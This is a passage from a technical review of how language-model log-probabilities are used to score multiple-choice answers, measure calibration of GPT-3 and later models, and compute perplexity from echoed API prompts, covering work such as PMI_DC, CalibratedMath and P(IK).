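Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason the summed and averaged scores do worse than PMI_DC. The table only weakly supports this. If they were right, removing competition should have raised the summed score to about the level of PMI_DC. This happened only for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, where there was little to gain. Across all eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, reversing the items raised the summed score for four, left it unchanged for one and lowered it for three, including the largest model.

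The agreement among all the rules on the reversed items also means little. Both versions of an item end in the same string, so dividing by that string's length or generic probability can't change which version scores higher.

Holtzman and colleagues suggest that PMI_DC did better on the original items because those are phrased more naturally, and because "so" and "because" are not perfect opposites. If they are right, the reversal changed the quality of the text as well as the competition, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

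### The datasets where PMI_DC fails

Three datasets did not fit the general pattern, and a different rule did best on each. Holtzman and colleagues inspected the questions and offered an explanation for each.

On HellaSwag, the average log-probability per token is the most accurate score. GPT-2 wrote the wrong endings and another model filtered them, so many are on topic but read strangely even without the context. The task is therefore largely to spot the ending that is coherent English, and PMI_DC subtracts much of that information. On ARC-Easy, the summed log-probability is the most accurate. Many correct answers are stock phrases from science lessons, such as the one about ocean water that evaporates and condenses, so an answer's high probability without the question is a useful clue. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, which Holtzman and colleagues consider too hard for these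 models. Always giving the more common answer scores 62.2 percent, and most of the scoring rules did worse.

The scores obtained by ignoring the question support this account and also help explain where the correction works. On ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, picking the most probable phrase without reading the question beats guessing by 11 and 18 points, so dividing by that probability discards useful information. On OpenBookQA the same strategy gets 10.6 percent, less than half the rate of guessing. The wrong answers there are usually the more common phrases, so any rule that penalises common phrases will improve accuracy, even if no unlisted synonym takes probability from the right answer. COPA is an exception, because PMI_DC helps there even though ignoring the question scores slightly above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

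Holtzman and colleagues also suggest why averaging over tokens often works. Tokenisers tend to produce vocabularies whose tokens are about equally frequent, so a phrase's token count roughly indicates how improbable the phrase is on its own. Dividing by length may therefore have an effect similar to subtracting the generic score.

### How much probability could the synonyms have taken?

Accuracy was the only evidence in these experiments. Wiegreffe and colleagues looked for a way to measure the competition itself. For each option ℓ, let G_ℓ be the set of all strings with the same meaning, including ℓ. The competition is the probability that goes to the unlisted members of these sets:

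SFC = Σ_ℓ [P(G_ℓ | x) − P(ℓ | x)]

Nobody can list every synonym, so this sum is out of reach. But the total probability on the listed options is easy to compute, and with the GPT-3 API the string scores from echo supplied it. Wiegreffe and colleagues call it the probability mass on answer choices, or PMA. Since all probabilities add up to at most 1, the synonyms can have no more than what the options leave over:

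0 ≤ SFC ≤ 1 − PMA

This gives a test for a single question. If the leftover probability is smaller than the gap between the two leading options, assigning it to synonyms could not change the answer, however it was divided. In the paper's example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for "puddle" would be only 0.45.

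In the invented example above, by contrast, the four options together have less than 0.4 percent of the probability. The rest could easily reverse their order, so the test is inconclusive.

In real prompts, as in the invented one, the listed options usually received little of the probability. When the prompt contained only the question and no solved examples, davinci put 1.2 percent of its probability on the listed options in MMLU, 1.3 percent in OpenBookQA and 0.2 percent in CommonsenseQA. The upper limit on the competition is therefore close to 100 percent, but the actual amount could be much smaller, because the remaining probability also covers unlisted wrong answers, remarks that don't answer the question and every other way of continuing the text.

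### Printing the options

Printing the options in the prompt is the simplest way to move probability onto them. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models with three kinds of prompt: the question alone, the question followed by the options as a list of phrases, and the question followed by lettered options. They scored the full text of each option for the first two kinds and only the letter for the third. They queried the GPT-3 models through the API between January and May 2023.

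These are the CommonsenseQA results with eight solved examples, where guessing would give 20 percent:

| Model | Prompt | Probability on the options | Accuracy | Accuracy with PMI_DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| curie | Question alone | 8.4% | 62.3% | 66.5% |
| curie | Options as phrases | 79.3% | 40.1% | 23.1% |
| curie | Lettered options | 99.3% | 21.2% | 18.7% |
| davinci | Question alone | 12.0% | 71.3% | 73.7% |
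| davinci | Options as phrases | 87.6% | 57.3% | 33.7% |
| davinci | Lettered options | 99.4% | 53.7% | 27.5% |
| text-davinci-003 | Question alone | 21.0% | 77.4% | 80.8% |
| text-davinci-003 | Options as phrases | 94.1% | 82.0% | 79.0% |
| text-davinci-003 | Lettered options | 99.9% | 81.8% | 78.0% |

Printing the options nearly eliminated the room for competition in every model, but accuracy rose only for text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Curie's accuracy fell 41 points, to about chance. The rows with lettered options are not a fair test of the competition hypothesis, because they also require the model to link each letter to its option, which the original GPT-3 models did poorly. The rows with phrases are a better test, because the scored text is the same as with the question alone. In those rows, both original GPT-3 models also did much worse after the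 competition had nearly disappeared.

The result also depended on the dataset. On OpenBookQA with eight examples, printing the options as phrases raised davinci's accuracy from 36.7 to 45.7 percent, while PMI_DC reached 60.2 percent with the question alone. If competition were the whole reason for the low score, removing it by printing the options should have helped about as much as the correction did. On MMLU, printing the options barely changed davinci's accuracy, which went from 41.0 to 40.3 percent.

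Across all the prompts and numbers of examples, the rank correlation between probability on the options and accuracy ranged from −0.91 to 1.00. The lowest was for OPT 30B, a model with public weights, on CommonsenseQA, and the highest was for FLAN-T5, an instruction-trained Google model, on all three datasets. Curie's correlation on CommonsenseQA was −0.88. Wiegreffe and colleagues also found that, on MMLU, adding the options to an otherwise empty prompt raised the probability on them by 67 percentage points on average. Adding the question raised that probability by only 3 points but raised accuracy by 12. The options specify which strings are allowed, and the question mostly changes how the model divides probability among them.

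PMI_DC always helped when the prompt contained only the question, but usually made results worse when the prompt also included the options (see the last column of the table). A likely cause is a mismatch between the two terms of the subtraction. Wiegreffe and colleagues followed the original method and computed the generic score without the options or solved examples. Including a rare phrase in the prompt makes it far more probable, even if it is wrong, but its generic score stays low, so rare wrong options get high corrected scores. They also tried including the options in the generic prompt, but that worked even less well.

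They advise leaving the options out and applying a correction when testing a model trained only to predict text, and printing lettered options without a correction when testing a model trained on instructions. Later results broadly agree, with exceptions. In *FIN-bench-v2* (2025), a set of Finnish tests, printing the options raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 27B on ARC-Challenge from 57 to 70 percent, but often hurt the Poro models, which were also trained on instructions. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) reports that the task matters too, with models doing markedly worse with letters when they have to continue a text, and that solved examples reduce this problem but don't remove it.

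### Giving every option its synonyms

A more direct test is to supply the missing synonyms and score them. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, had Claude write paraphrases of each option, so that each had up to six wordings. They scored all the wordings and gave each option either the score of its best one or the logarithm of the summed probabilities. The second rule is the closest practical approach to what Wiegreffe and colleagues define as a prediction free of competition. The models had 1 to 8 billion weights, and each prompt contained five solved examples. In English the accuracies were:

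| Model and dataset | Original wording | Only the correct answer reworded | All options, best wording | All options, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, ARC-Easy | 72.3% | 79.9% | 70.5% | 71.2% |
| 3 billion, ARC-Challenge | 46.9% | 61.3% | 48.3% | 48.9% |
| 8 billion, ARC-Challenge | 54.4% | 68.2% | 56.7% | 57.3% |
| 3 billion, HellaSwag | 49.4% | 55.3% | 46.4% | 46.6% |

Rewording only the correct answer raises accuracy by 6 to 14 points, but this isn't strong evidence for Holtzman and colleagues' argument, because the correct answer gets several chances to score highest and each wrong answer gets only one. When all the options are reworded, accuracy changes by at most 3 points, and it falls as often as it rises.

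Individual questions show both effects. In a question about identifying minerals, the correct option, "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile", had a log-probability of −28.9. Rewording it as "Streak test" raised the score to −10.6 and made it the top-scoring option, as expected from the whirlpool bath example. In a genetics question, a wrong option about genes that disappear and reappear in later generations rose from −30.3 to −12.7 when reworded as "Genes can skip generations", and overtook the right answer. On ARC-Easy, the smallest English model corrected 102 answers and lost 149 that had been correct.

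The 2021 explanation therefore holds only in part. Synonyms do take probability from listed answers, and the wording of an option can decide a question. But synonyms also take probability from wrong options, and the explanation works only if the right answer loses more than the wrong ones. In these tests it usually didn't lose much more. Five machine-written paraphrases don't cover every synonym, though, and competition may matter more on OpenBookQA, where PMI_DC had its largest gain and which the experiment didn't include. PMI_DC is better understood as a correction for how common a phrase is, whatever the reason. A correct phrase can be rare because it has unlisted synonyms or because the test writer chose unusual words.

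Janeiro and colleagues also tested whether PMI scoring removes the effect of wording. They trained one model on English documents and another on Spanish translations of them, so both should have learned the same facts. On ARC-Easy, the English model led by 5.3 points with summed scores and still led by 4.4 with PMI. The gap vanished when the models generated their own answers. PMI also lowered the English model's accuracy from 71.6 to 61.2 percent, almost the same loss as for the largest GPT-3 on this dataset. Large models were also sensitive to wording, since rewording only the correct answer raised the scores of models with 70 to 120 billion weights by 5 to 9 points.

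### PMI scoring after GPT-3

PMI has continued to work better on some datasets than on others. Gu and colleagues compared four scoring rules on 15 open models, using five solved examples. PMI with the generic prompt "Answer:" was best for all 15 models on OpenBookQA, for two-thirds of them on ARC-Challenge and for just over half on CommonsenseQA. It was best for none on HellaSwag or ARC-Easy, where dividing by the number of characters usually won. Gu and colleagues recommend PMI for the first three datasets, whose answers tend to contain unexpected words. PMI also won more often than any other rule on MMLU, but they chose the character rule there because PMI requires extra computation. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) still used PMI for the same three datasets.

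*Diverse Retrieval-Augmented In-Context Learning for Dialogue State Tracking* (2023) adapted the idea to a task other than multiple choice. Its system writes updates to a structured record of a conversation, and many strings can describe the same update.

Even with the correction, strong models score lower when the prompt leaves out the answer options. In Gu and colleagues' tests on ARC-Challenge, Llama3-70B scored 93.7 percent when it chose a letter from a printed list of options. It scored 69.0 percent when the prompt contained only the question, even with the correction they recommend for that dataset.

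Qian and colleagues found a similar decline in PMI's usefulness in October 2026. One of their criteria was how far the best model scored above chance, relative to the noise in the scores. On this criterion, PMI won 66 percent of its comparisons with other normalisation rules among models with 2 billion weights, but only 17 percent among three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Even for the small models, PMI won only 18 percent of comparisons on how steadily scores rose during training, and dividing by the number of characters worked better overall.

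## Measuring whether GPT-3's confidence matched its accuracy

Contextual calibration and PMI_DC can change which answer gets the highest score, but they don't make the score a trustworthy probability. A researcher who wants to know when to rely on GPT-3 needs its confidence to be calibrated in the statistical sense: of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence, 70 percent should be right. If p_M is the probability that a model assigns to its own answer being correct, perfect calibration means

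Pr(the answer is correct | p_M = p) = p

for every p from 0 to 1.

### Calibration curves and error scores

Few answers in a test will have a confidence of exactly 70 percent, so researchers group answers with similar confidence into bins. For each bin, they compute the average confidence and the accuracy, which is the share of answers that are correct. They then plot accuracy against confidence to get a calibration curve, which follows the diagonal if the model is perfectly calibrated and runs below it if the model is overconfident.

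Here are twelve invented answers in three bins. To keep the sums short, all the answers in a bin have the same confidence:

| Confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1 of 4 | 25% | 10 points |
| 55% | 2 of 4 | 50% | 5 points |
| 90% | 3 of 4 | 75% | 15 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

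ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

In the example it is 10 points. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, put the same number of answers in each of K bins, so every bin has equal weight, and call the result the mean absolute deviation, or MAD:

MAD = (1/K) Σ_b |acc_b − conf_b|

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) computes the same quantity with ten bins but calls it ECE. Other researchers use bins of equal width, such as 0 to 10 percent, so ECE figures from different papers are not always comparable. Another variant, the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, is the square root of the average squared gap, which gives large gaps more weight. In the example, it is 10.8 points.

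The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence p_i and the outcome c_i, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ_i (p_i − c_i)²

The twelve answers have a Brier score of 0.22, where lower is better. A model that assigned 50 percent confidence to every answer would have no calibration error here, because half of the answers are right, but its confidence would be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score would be worse, at 0.25.

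Small bins also make calibration error noisy. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers with 50 percent confidence, the accuracy in that bin will differ from 50 percent by 12 points on average, through chance alone.

### What could serve as confidence

For multiple-choice questions, the natural measure of confidence is the chosen letter's probability divided by the total probability of all the option letters. A list of five tokens is usually long enough to calculate this. Sneiderman shortened the token lists of four self-hosted models and found that calibration error on these questions stayed flat for lists of five or more tokens.

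For a written-out answer, the researcher can use the string score but has to choose how to convert it into a probability. Suppose GPT-3 rounds a number to "57,400" and the answer's three tokens have log-probabilities of −0.4, −0.1 and −0.7. Their sum is −1.2, which gives a probability of 30 percent, while their average is −0.4, which gives 67 percent. Either number might rank answers well, but they can't both be accurate measures of confidence. Lin and colleagues use a normalised log-probability, presumably the average per token, and call it the answer logit, although it comes from log-probabilities.

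Another way to measure confidence is to ask GPT-3 whether its answer is correct. The researcher writes a prompt containing the question, GPT-3's answer and the words "True/false:", then reads the log-probability of "True" as the next token. Lin and colleagues call this the indirect logit. It requires one more request per question. If "True" is missing from the top-token list, the researcher could get its log-probability with the echo parameter.

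GPT-3 could also state its confidence in text, such as "Confidence: 61%", without using log-probabilities. Lin and colleagues call this verbalized probability. They credit Gwern Branwen with showing in 2020 that GPT-3 could do this on simple trivia questions when given examples and an instructive prompt.

### Average confidence by subject on MMLU

Hendrycks and colleagues also used the letter probabilities from MMLU to measure GPT-3's calibration. They took the probability of the predicted letter as GPT-3's confidence and compared average confidence with accuracy in each subject.

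| | No solved examples | Solved examples |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap in any subject | 24 points | 14 points |
| Correlation of confidence and accuracy across subjects | 0.63 | 0.81 |

A gap of 24 points is about five standard errors even in a subject with only 100 questions, so chance can't explain it. The correlations show that GPT-3 tended to be more confident in subjects where it did better, but not that it was calibrated, since a model whose confidence was always 20 points above its accuracy would have a correlation of 1.

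The paper doesn't specify whether its authors rescaled the four letter probabilities to add up to 1, which could change the measured confidence a good deal. If A has a probability of 0.42 and the four letters together have 0.80, the confidence in A is 42 percent without rescaling and 52.5 percent with it. Without solved examples, a model is more likely to put probability on tokens that aren't letters. Unrescaled confidence would then be low because of the format rather than uncertainty about the answer.

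Subject averages can also hide errors, because overconfident answers cancel underconfident ones. Hendrycks and colleagues also report the RMS calibration error, which compares confidence with accuracy among groups of answers with similar confidence within a subject. On elementary mathematics, it was 19.4 percent when the prompt contained no solved examples.

GPT-3 made some of its mistakes with very high confidence. When asked how many chromosomes all human somatic cells contain, it chose 23 with 97.5 percent confidence, even with solved examples in the prompt. The correct answer is 46, or 23 pairs. Hendrycks and colleagues found that many high-confidence mistakes were, like this one, correct answers to slightly different questions.

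GPT-3's difficulty with lettered answers probably explains part of its miscalibration. The original model was poor at matching letters to options, so the probability it assigned to "A" reflected any tendency to favor certain letters as well as its knowledge. The MMLU result therefore describes only the calibration of letter probabilities, and GPT-3 might have been better or worse calibrated by another measure.

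### CalibratedMath

Lin, Hilton and Evans, who had also written TruthfulQA, wanted to know whether GPT-3 could learn to state its confidence and whether the skill would carry over to new kinds of question. They built CalibratedMath, a set of 21 arithmetic tasks in three groups:

| Group | Tasks | Examples | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add-subtract | 7 | "What is 14 + 27?", rounding, continuing a sequence | Training |
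| Multi-answer | 6 | "Name any prime number smaller than 100?" | Testing |
| Multiply-divide | 8 | "What is 515 mod 8?", percentages, fractions | Testing |

Arithmetic was a suitable test because GPT-3's abilities differ so much from a person's that it couldn't do well by copying how people express doubt. The researchers used davinci through the API. Smaller models were so weak at arithmetic that they could have been reasonably calibrated by stating 0 percent confidence in every answer.

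Training the model to write its confidence took these steps:

1. Split each task into sub-tasks by the number of digits and the way the numbers are written. The add-subtract group has 109 of them.
2. Draw 100 questions from each sub-task and record GPT-3's answers, always taking the likeliest token.
3. Work out GPT-3's accuracy on each sub-task.
4. Fine-tune GPT-3 on the questions and its own answers, with the sub-task's accuracy as the confidence to write.

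The labels describe a type of question, not a particular answer. In a sample prompt from the paper, GPT-3 correctly rounds 57,368 to 57,400, but the answer is labeled with 19 percent confidence because GPT-3 got most questions of that type wrong. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, noting that "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low label because most two-digit multiplications are hard for GPT-3. They stopped training after about 2,700 of the roughly 10,000 examples, when fitting the sub-task averages more closely no longer improved the predictions for single questions.

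For the indirect logit, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on the same questions and answers, with "True" or "False" as the label. They did no training for the answer logit. As a baseline, they gave every answer the same confidence, using the value that worked best on the training questions. GPT-3's answers stayed fixed throughout, so the experiment scored only the confidence.

The results are below. MSE is the Brier score multiplied by 100, and lower is better in every column:

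| Method | MSE, multi-answer | MSE, multiply-divide | MAD, multi-answer | MAD, multiply-divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant baseline | 34.1 | 15.3 | 31.1 | 8.5 |
| Answer logit | 37.4 | 10.4 | 33.7 | 9.4 |
| Indirect logit | 33.7 | 11.7 | 38.4 | 7.1 |
| Verbalized numbers | 22.0 | 15.5 | 16.4 | 19.0 |

Verbalized numbers win clearly on the multi-answer questions. On multiplication and division, both logit methods beat them by a wide margin.

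The baseline's scores help to show how good these results are. If a test set has accuracy a, a constant confidence c has a Brier score of

a(1 − a) + (c − a)²

and its MAD is the distance between c and a. Solving for both test sets gives a constant of about 26 percent, an accuracy of about 58 percent on multi-answer questions and about 18 percent on multiply-divide. The best possible constants, 58 and 18 percent, would therefore have had MSEs of about 24.4 and 14.6.

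On multi-answer questions, verbalized numbers do better than that ideal constant, so they must contain some information about which answers are right. The other methods do worse than a constant 50 percent, which would score 25.0. The trained ones were badly underconfident because most of the training answers were wrong, while most of the test answers were right. The answer logit involved no training, but it is too low when GPT-3 divides its probability among several correct answers. If GPT-3 spreads 80 percent of its probability evenly over ten prime numbers, the one it writes has a probability of only 8 percent, even though it is a correct answer.

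On multiplication and division, the answer logit has the lowest MSE and requires no training. Verbalized probability matches the constant baseline on MSE, but its MAD is more than twice the baseline's, so Lin and colleagues' statement that the two match is true only of the MSE.

### How far the win for stated confidence extends

In another version of the experiment, GPT-3 chose among five words that stood for 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent. The researchers used arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" because they worked very slightly better than words like "low" and "high". This version had an MSE of 29.0 on multi-answer questions, much worse than the version that used numbers, and 12.7 on multiply-divide, which was better.

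Lin and colleagues also trained on multiply-divide and tested on the other two groups. The MSE of verbalized numbers on multi-answer questions rose from 22.0 to 36.3, well above the 25.0 from always giving 50 percent confidence. The answer logit had a slightly higher MSE, 37.4, but a lower MAD, 33.7 against 40.7. Few labels in this training set were above 50 percent, and the fine-tuned model apparently wrote only percentages it had seen in training. So the good result in the main experiment depended partly on having enough easy questions in the training set.

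The researchers considered whether GPT-3 had merely learned rules of thumb, such as low confidence for large numbers. They fitted a simple statistical model to the number of digits, the operation and the number format. Its MSE was 29.7 on multi-answer questions and 17.7 on multiply-divide, worse than verbalized probability, and they concluded that such rules can't fully explain the results. That is probably right, but the margins are uneven. On multi-answer questions, the five-word version's MSE was only 0.7 points better than the statistical model's. On multiply-divide, the version with numbers had a slightly worse MAD than the statistical model, 19.0 against 18.5.

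### Expected Value decoding

A model that writes its confidence normally writes the likeliest token and discards the rest. Lin and colleagues also tried what they call Expected Value decoding, which uses the top-token list at the point where the confidence should appear. Each of the five likeliest tokens stands for a percentage v_i, and the method weights it by its probability p_i:

EV = Σ_{i=1}^{5} p_i · v_i

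If "high" means 70 percent, "medium" means 50 percent, and the model gives each word a probability of one half, the weighted average is 60 percent, which none of the five words could express alone.

When the five tokens don't hold all the probability, a weighted sum of their values treats the missing probability as if it all stood for 0 percent. Suppose the list after "Confidence:" is 44 (probability 0.30), 19 (0.20), 67 (0.15), 59 (0.12) and 0 (0.08). The weighted sum is 34.1, but the weights add up to only 0.85. Dividing by 0.85 gives 40.2. The full distribution could give anything from 34.1 to 49.1, because the missing 0.15 could stand for any values from 0 to 100 percent.

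The method made little difference for the fine-tuned models, lowering the MSE of verbalized numbers on multi-answer questions from 22.0 to 21.5. It mattered more when GPT-3 had seen few examples, and Lin and colleagues used it to test whether GPT-3 could learn the task from the prompt alone.

For each test question, they took a new random sample of up to 50 examples from the add-subtract set. With a fixed set, GPT-3 tended to copy the confidence in the most recent example, much as it repeated the last label in classification prompts. With few examples, its confidence was visibly uncalibrated. Calibration began to improve at about 25 examples, and with 50 it was almost as good as the fine-tuned model's on both test sets.

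Fifty examples cover less than half of the 109 sub-tasks, so GPT-3 could hardly have learned from them how hard each type of question was. Lin and colleagues suggest that it already had internal features related to whether its answers were right, and that the examples showed it how to use them. They also used a related GPT-3 model to turn the questions and answers into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text). A simple linear classifier trained on these embeddings could partly separate right answers from wrong ones on multiply-divide, which the researchers call tentative evidence for their view.

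### Uncertainty about wording and about the claim

Lin and colleagues' more basic objection to the answer logit is that GPT-3's log-probabilities measure uncertainty about which tokens come next, whereas a person who says that a vaccine will probably work is expressing uncertainty about the vaccine. If a claim can be worded in many ways, each wording can have a low probability even if the model is fully confident in the claim.

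This is surface form competition again, but it harms calibration more than ranking. Any loss of probability lowers the confidence, but the ranking stays about the same if every option loses a similar proportion. Lin and colleagues describe earlier work by Jiang and colleagues, who paraphrased answers by translating them into another language and back, then added up the paraphrases' probabilities. This improved calibration, but it doesn't help when a question has many different right answers.

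The objection hardly applies to questions with lettered options, because the wording of the answer is fixed. It is also weak for sums with one answer, where the answer logit did best. It is strongest for questions like "Name any prime number", where the answer logit did worst.

Scoring "True" after a proposed answer avoids splitting probability among different phrasings and different correct answers, because the judgement is always "True" or "False". But the probability of "True" is still not guaranteed to match how often the model is right. For example, the prompt may favour "True" whatever the answer is. The indirect logit's MAD of 38.4 on multi-answer questions was the highest in the main comparison, which shows that avoiding the splitting is not enough to produce well-calibrated probabilities.

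*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts (2025)* also weakens the objection. It treats differently worded answers with the same meaning as one answer, and finds nearly all the base models it tested (models trained only to predict text) well calibrated on that measure, including models with fewer than a billion weights. Training on tokens can therefore produce sensible uncertainty about claims. But the log-probability of a single string doesn't measure that uncertainty, so an API user would have had to sample many answers and group them by meaning.

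### Anthropic's tests with full access

Kadavath and colleagues worked at Anthropic on the company's own models, which had 800 million to 52 billion weights, so they could see every token's probability and retrain the networks. Their calibration results were much better than those for GPT-3 on MMLU. When the prompt listed lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated on MMLU, TruthfulQA and the many tasks in BIG Bench. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included solved examples.

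Calibration depended heavily on the question format. It was worse when the model had to write out the chosen answer instead of its letter, and much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above". Even the largest model chose that option too rarely, and solved examples didn't fix this.

These findings contradict the MMLU result for GPT-3 less directly than they seem to. The models were different, and Kadavath and colleagues pooled questions from all subjects to draw their calibration curves, so overconfidence in law could cancel underconfidence in history. Hendrycks and colleagues looked at each subject separately. Kadavath and colleagues' curves also include the probabilities of the options the model didn't choose. They point out that this gives a smaller error than using only the top choice, which is how they calculate their ECE figures.

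They tested "True" scoring as well, under the name P(True). The prompt showed a question and a proposed answer, then offered "(A) True" and "(B) False". When people had written the proposed answers, the 52-billion-weight model was well calibrated except at the extremes, where it was overconfident. When the model judged its own answers without solved examples, P(True) was usually close to 50 percent and poorly calibrated. Adding 20 solved examples improved it considerably. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, mostly on questions with short answers.

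An API user could have reproduced all of this except the full distributions. The next experiment required access to the network because the researchers added a new output to each model and trained it to predict P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer, from the question alone. For the training data, they had the model answer each trivia question 30 times and recorded how often it was right.

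They measured success partly by AUROC, the probability that a question the model can answer gets a higher score than one it can't, with 0.5 being chance. On new trivia questions, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864 and a Brier score of 0.151. On LAMBADA, which asks for a missing word in a passage, it reached an AUROC of only 0.606, and its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 50 percent. Its P(IK) was low for nearly every passage. Training on four kinds of task, including LAMBADA, improved its LAMBADA AUROC to 0.853 and its Brier score to 0.108. Full access therefore didn't solve the problem Lin and colleagues had met through the API, that confidence learned on one kind of question can be badly wrong on another.

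### Base models and post-trained models

The GPT-3 API offered both base models, such as davinci, and instruction-trained models, such as text-davinci-003. Later evidence suggests that log-probabilities from the two kinds are not equally trustworthy.

Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested models after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards responses that people prefer. These models looked very badly calibrated, but dividing their logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. Someone with only log-probabilities can make the same adjustment to a set of answer letters by raising each probability to the power 1/2.5 and dividing by the new total. If one letter has 97 percent and three others have 1 percent each, the leading letter's share falls to 67.5 percent. The order of the letters doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. Kadavath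 and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that no temperature could correct.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested several families of open models on 22,267 factual questions, before and after post-training. Post-training raised the ECE of Mistral-Nemo-12B from 0.017 to 0.264, and that of LLaMA-3.1-8B from 0.018 to 0.262. The base models made 38 to 104 high-confidence errors each. After post-training, wrong answers often had a probability of at least 95 percent.

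The kind of post-training affects calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compares three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one trained to imitate example responses, and one trained further by direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse responses. Only the last was significantly miscalibrated. The paper's explanation is that the other two learned from a proper loss, which a model can minimise only by making its probabilities match the real frequencies, while preference training doesn't require this match. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites another cause in some RLHF systems, where the model that scores responses during training tends to favour confident ones whether or not they are correct.

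*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that base models were calibrated on mathematics questions when they had to answer immediately, but not when they could reason first. The measurements on GPT-3 and Anthropic's early models used mostly immediate answers, so they don't show whether confidence matches accuracy after a long chain of reasoning.

Post-training also affects how a model judges a proposed answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when it comes from the user. A researcher who uses the probability of "True" to measure such a model's confidence may therefore get different results depending on whose turn contains the answer.

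Because of these problems, many researchers now ask post-trained models to state their confidence, as Lin and colleagues did with GPT-3. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites evidence that for instruction-trained models, stated confidence is better calibrated than token probabilities. It can still be poorly calibrated. Scale, a company that runs AI evaluations, asked OpenAI's o1 to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 percent on the questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. The model gave high figures for most of its answers. The later o3 spread its figures almost evenly over the range, but Scale points out that this doesn't make them meaningful.

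Correcting the confidence afterwards can work well if labelled data is available. *BAS* (2026) corrected the confidence of five models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, where their raw ECE was typically 60 to 90 percent. It used isotonic regression, which maps each confidence to a new value without reversing the order of any two answers, and fitted the map to a separate set of questions. The ECE fell to low single digits, and fairly small sets were enough for most of the improvement. Like any such correction, the map's accuracy depends on how closely those questions match the ones that users later ask. *BaseCal* (2026) avoids labelled data by using the better calibration of the base model to correct its post-trained version, but it reads the network's internal states, which an API like GPT-3's doesn't return.

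## Measuring the perplexity of a given text through echoed prompts

Perplexity measures how predictable a whole text is to a model. While echo worked, outsiders could measure GPT-3's perplexity on a text of their choice without access to the weights. The API listed only a few possible tokens at each position, but this didn't prevent the measurement, because perplexity uses only the log-probabilities of the tokens that appear in the text.

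For a text with tokens x_1 to x_T, the formula is

PPL = exp( −(1/(T−1)) Σ_{t=2}^{T} log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) )

The average covers T − 1 tokens because x_1 has no score. These are the echoed values from the January 2022 request with the prompt "Hello, my name is":

| Token | Log-probability |
|---|---|
| "," | −1.700 |
| " my" | −3.099 |
| " name" | −0.333 |
| " is" | −0.057 |
| Sum | −5.189 |
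| Average | −1.297 |

The perplexity is e^1.297, or 3.66, the same as for a choice among 3.66 equally likely tokens at every step. A program has to skip the null value for "Hello", because counting it as 0 gives "Hello" a probability of 1 and lowers the perplexity to 2.82.

The Python library CAPPr has a function that returns the log-probability of each token in a supplied text. The function adds a space before the text, a default meant for another feature. According to the documentation, users who aren't using that feature should turn it off.

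### Choosing a prompt by its likelihood

In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) scored supplied text to test whether a researcher with only five labelled examples could choose a good prompt. Earlier work had often chosen prompts by their accuracy on many more labelled examples, so it is doubtful that the model learned the task from only a few.

They used LAMA, the test of factual recall, with an average of 12 prompt wordings for each of its 41 relations. They queried four GPT-3 models through OpenAI's API and ran GPT-2 and a compressed version of it on their own hardware. With x_k for the question in example k and y_k for its answer, they judged each wording by two scores, where lower is better:

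CV = −(1/5) Σ_k log p(y_k | the other four examples, x_k)

MDL = −(1/5) Σ_k log p(y_k | examples 1 to k−1, x_k)

Cross-validation (CV) tests the model on each example after showing it the rest. Minimum description length (MDL) measures how compactly the model could encode the answers if it saw the examples one after another. Perez and colleagues used log-probabilities instead of accuracy because, with only five examples, many prompts would tie on accuracy.

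They averaged both scores over all 120 orders of the five examples. With echo, one request returns the log-probabilities of all five answers in a given order. Together these give the MDL score for that order, and the log-probability of the fifth answer, which follows the other four examples, is one term of the CV score. The researchers also put a test question at the end of each text, so the same 120 passes measured the prompt's accuracy.

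Perez and colleagues found that likelihood was a weak guide to choosing prompts. The prompts selected this way were on average 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the best available prompt, and closed only 20 to 40 percent of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. With the largest GPT-3 model, selecting by cross-validation yielded the best prompt 21 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for random choice.

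The risk of choosing a bad prompt was also high. For most of the models, the selected prompt beat the average prompt only about 56 percent of the time with cross-validation and 55 percent with minimum description length. In about 27 percent of cases, selection lowered accuracy by around 13 percent. A more cautious rule that penalised prompts with variable scores did not help.

The researchers also tried the likelihood of the whole text, including the questions and the wording of the prompt:

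−log p(x, y) = −log p(y | x) − log p(x)

Choosing prompts by low perplexity did no better, and their accuracy was again close to that of random prompts. The extra term, −log p(x), measures how predictable the question and its wording are, not whether the wording draws out the right fact. Because it is a sum over tokens, it also favours short prompts.

All the GPT-3 experiments together cost $2,826.73 in API fees.

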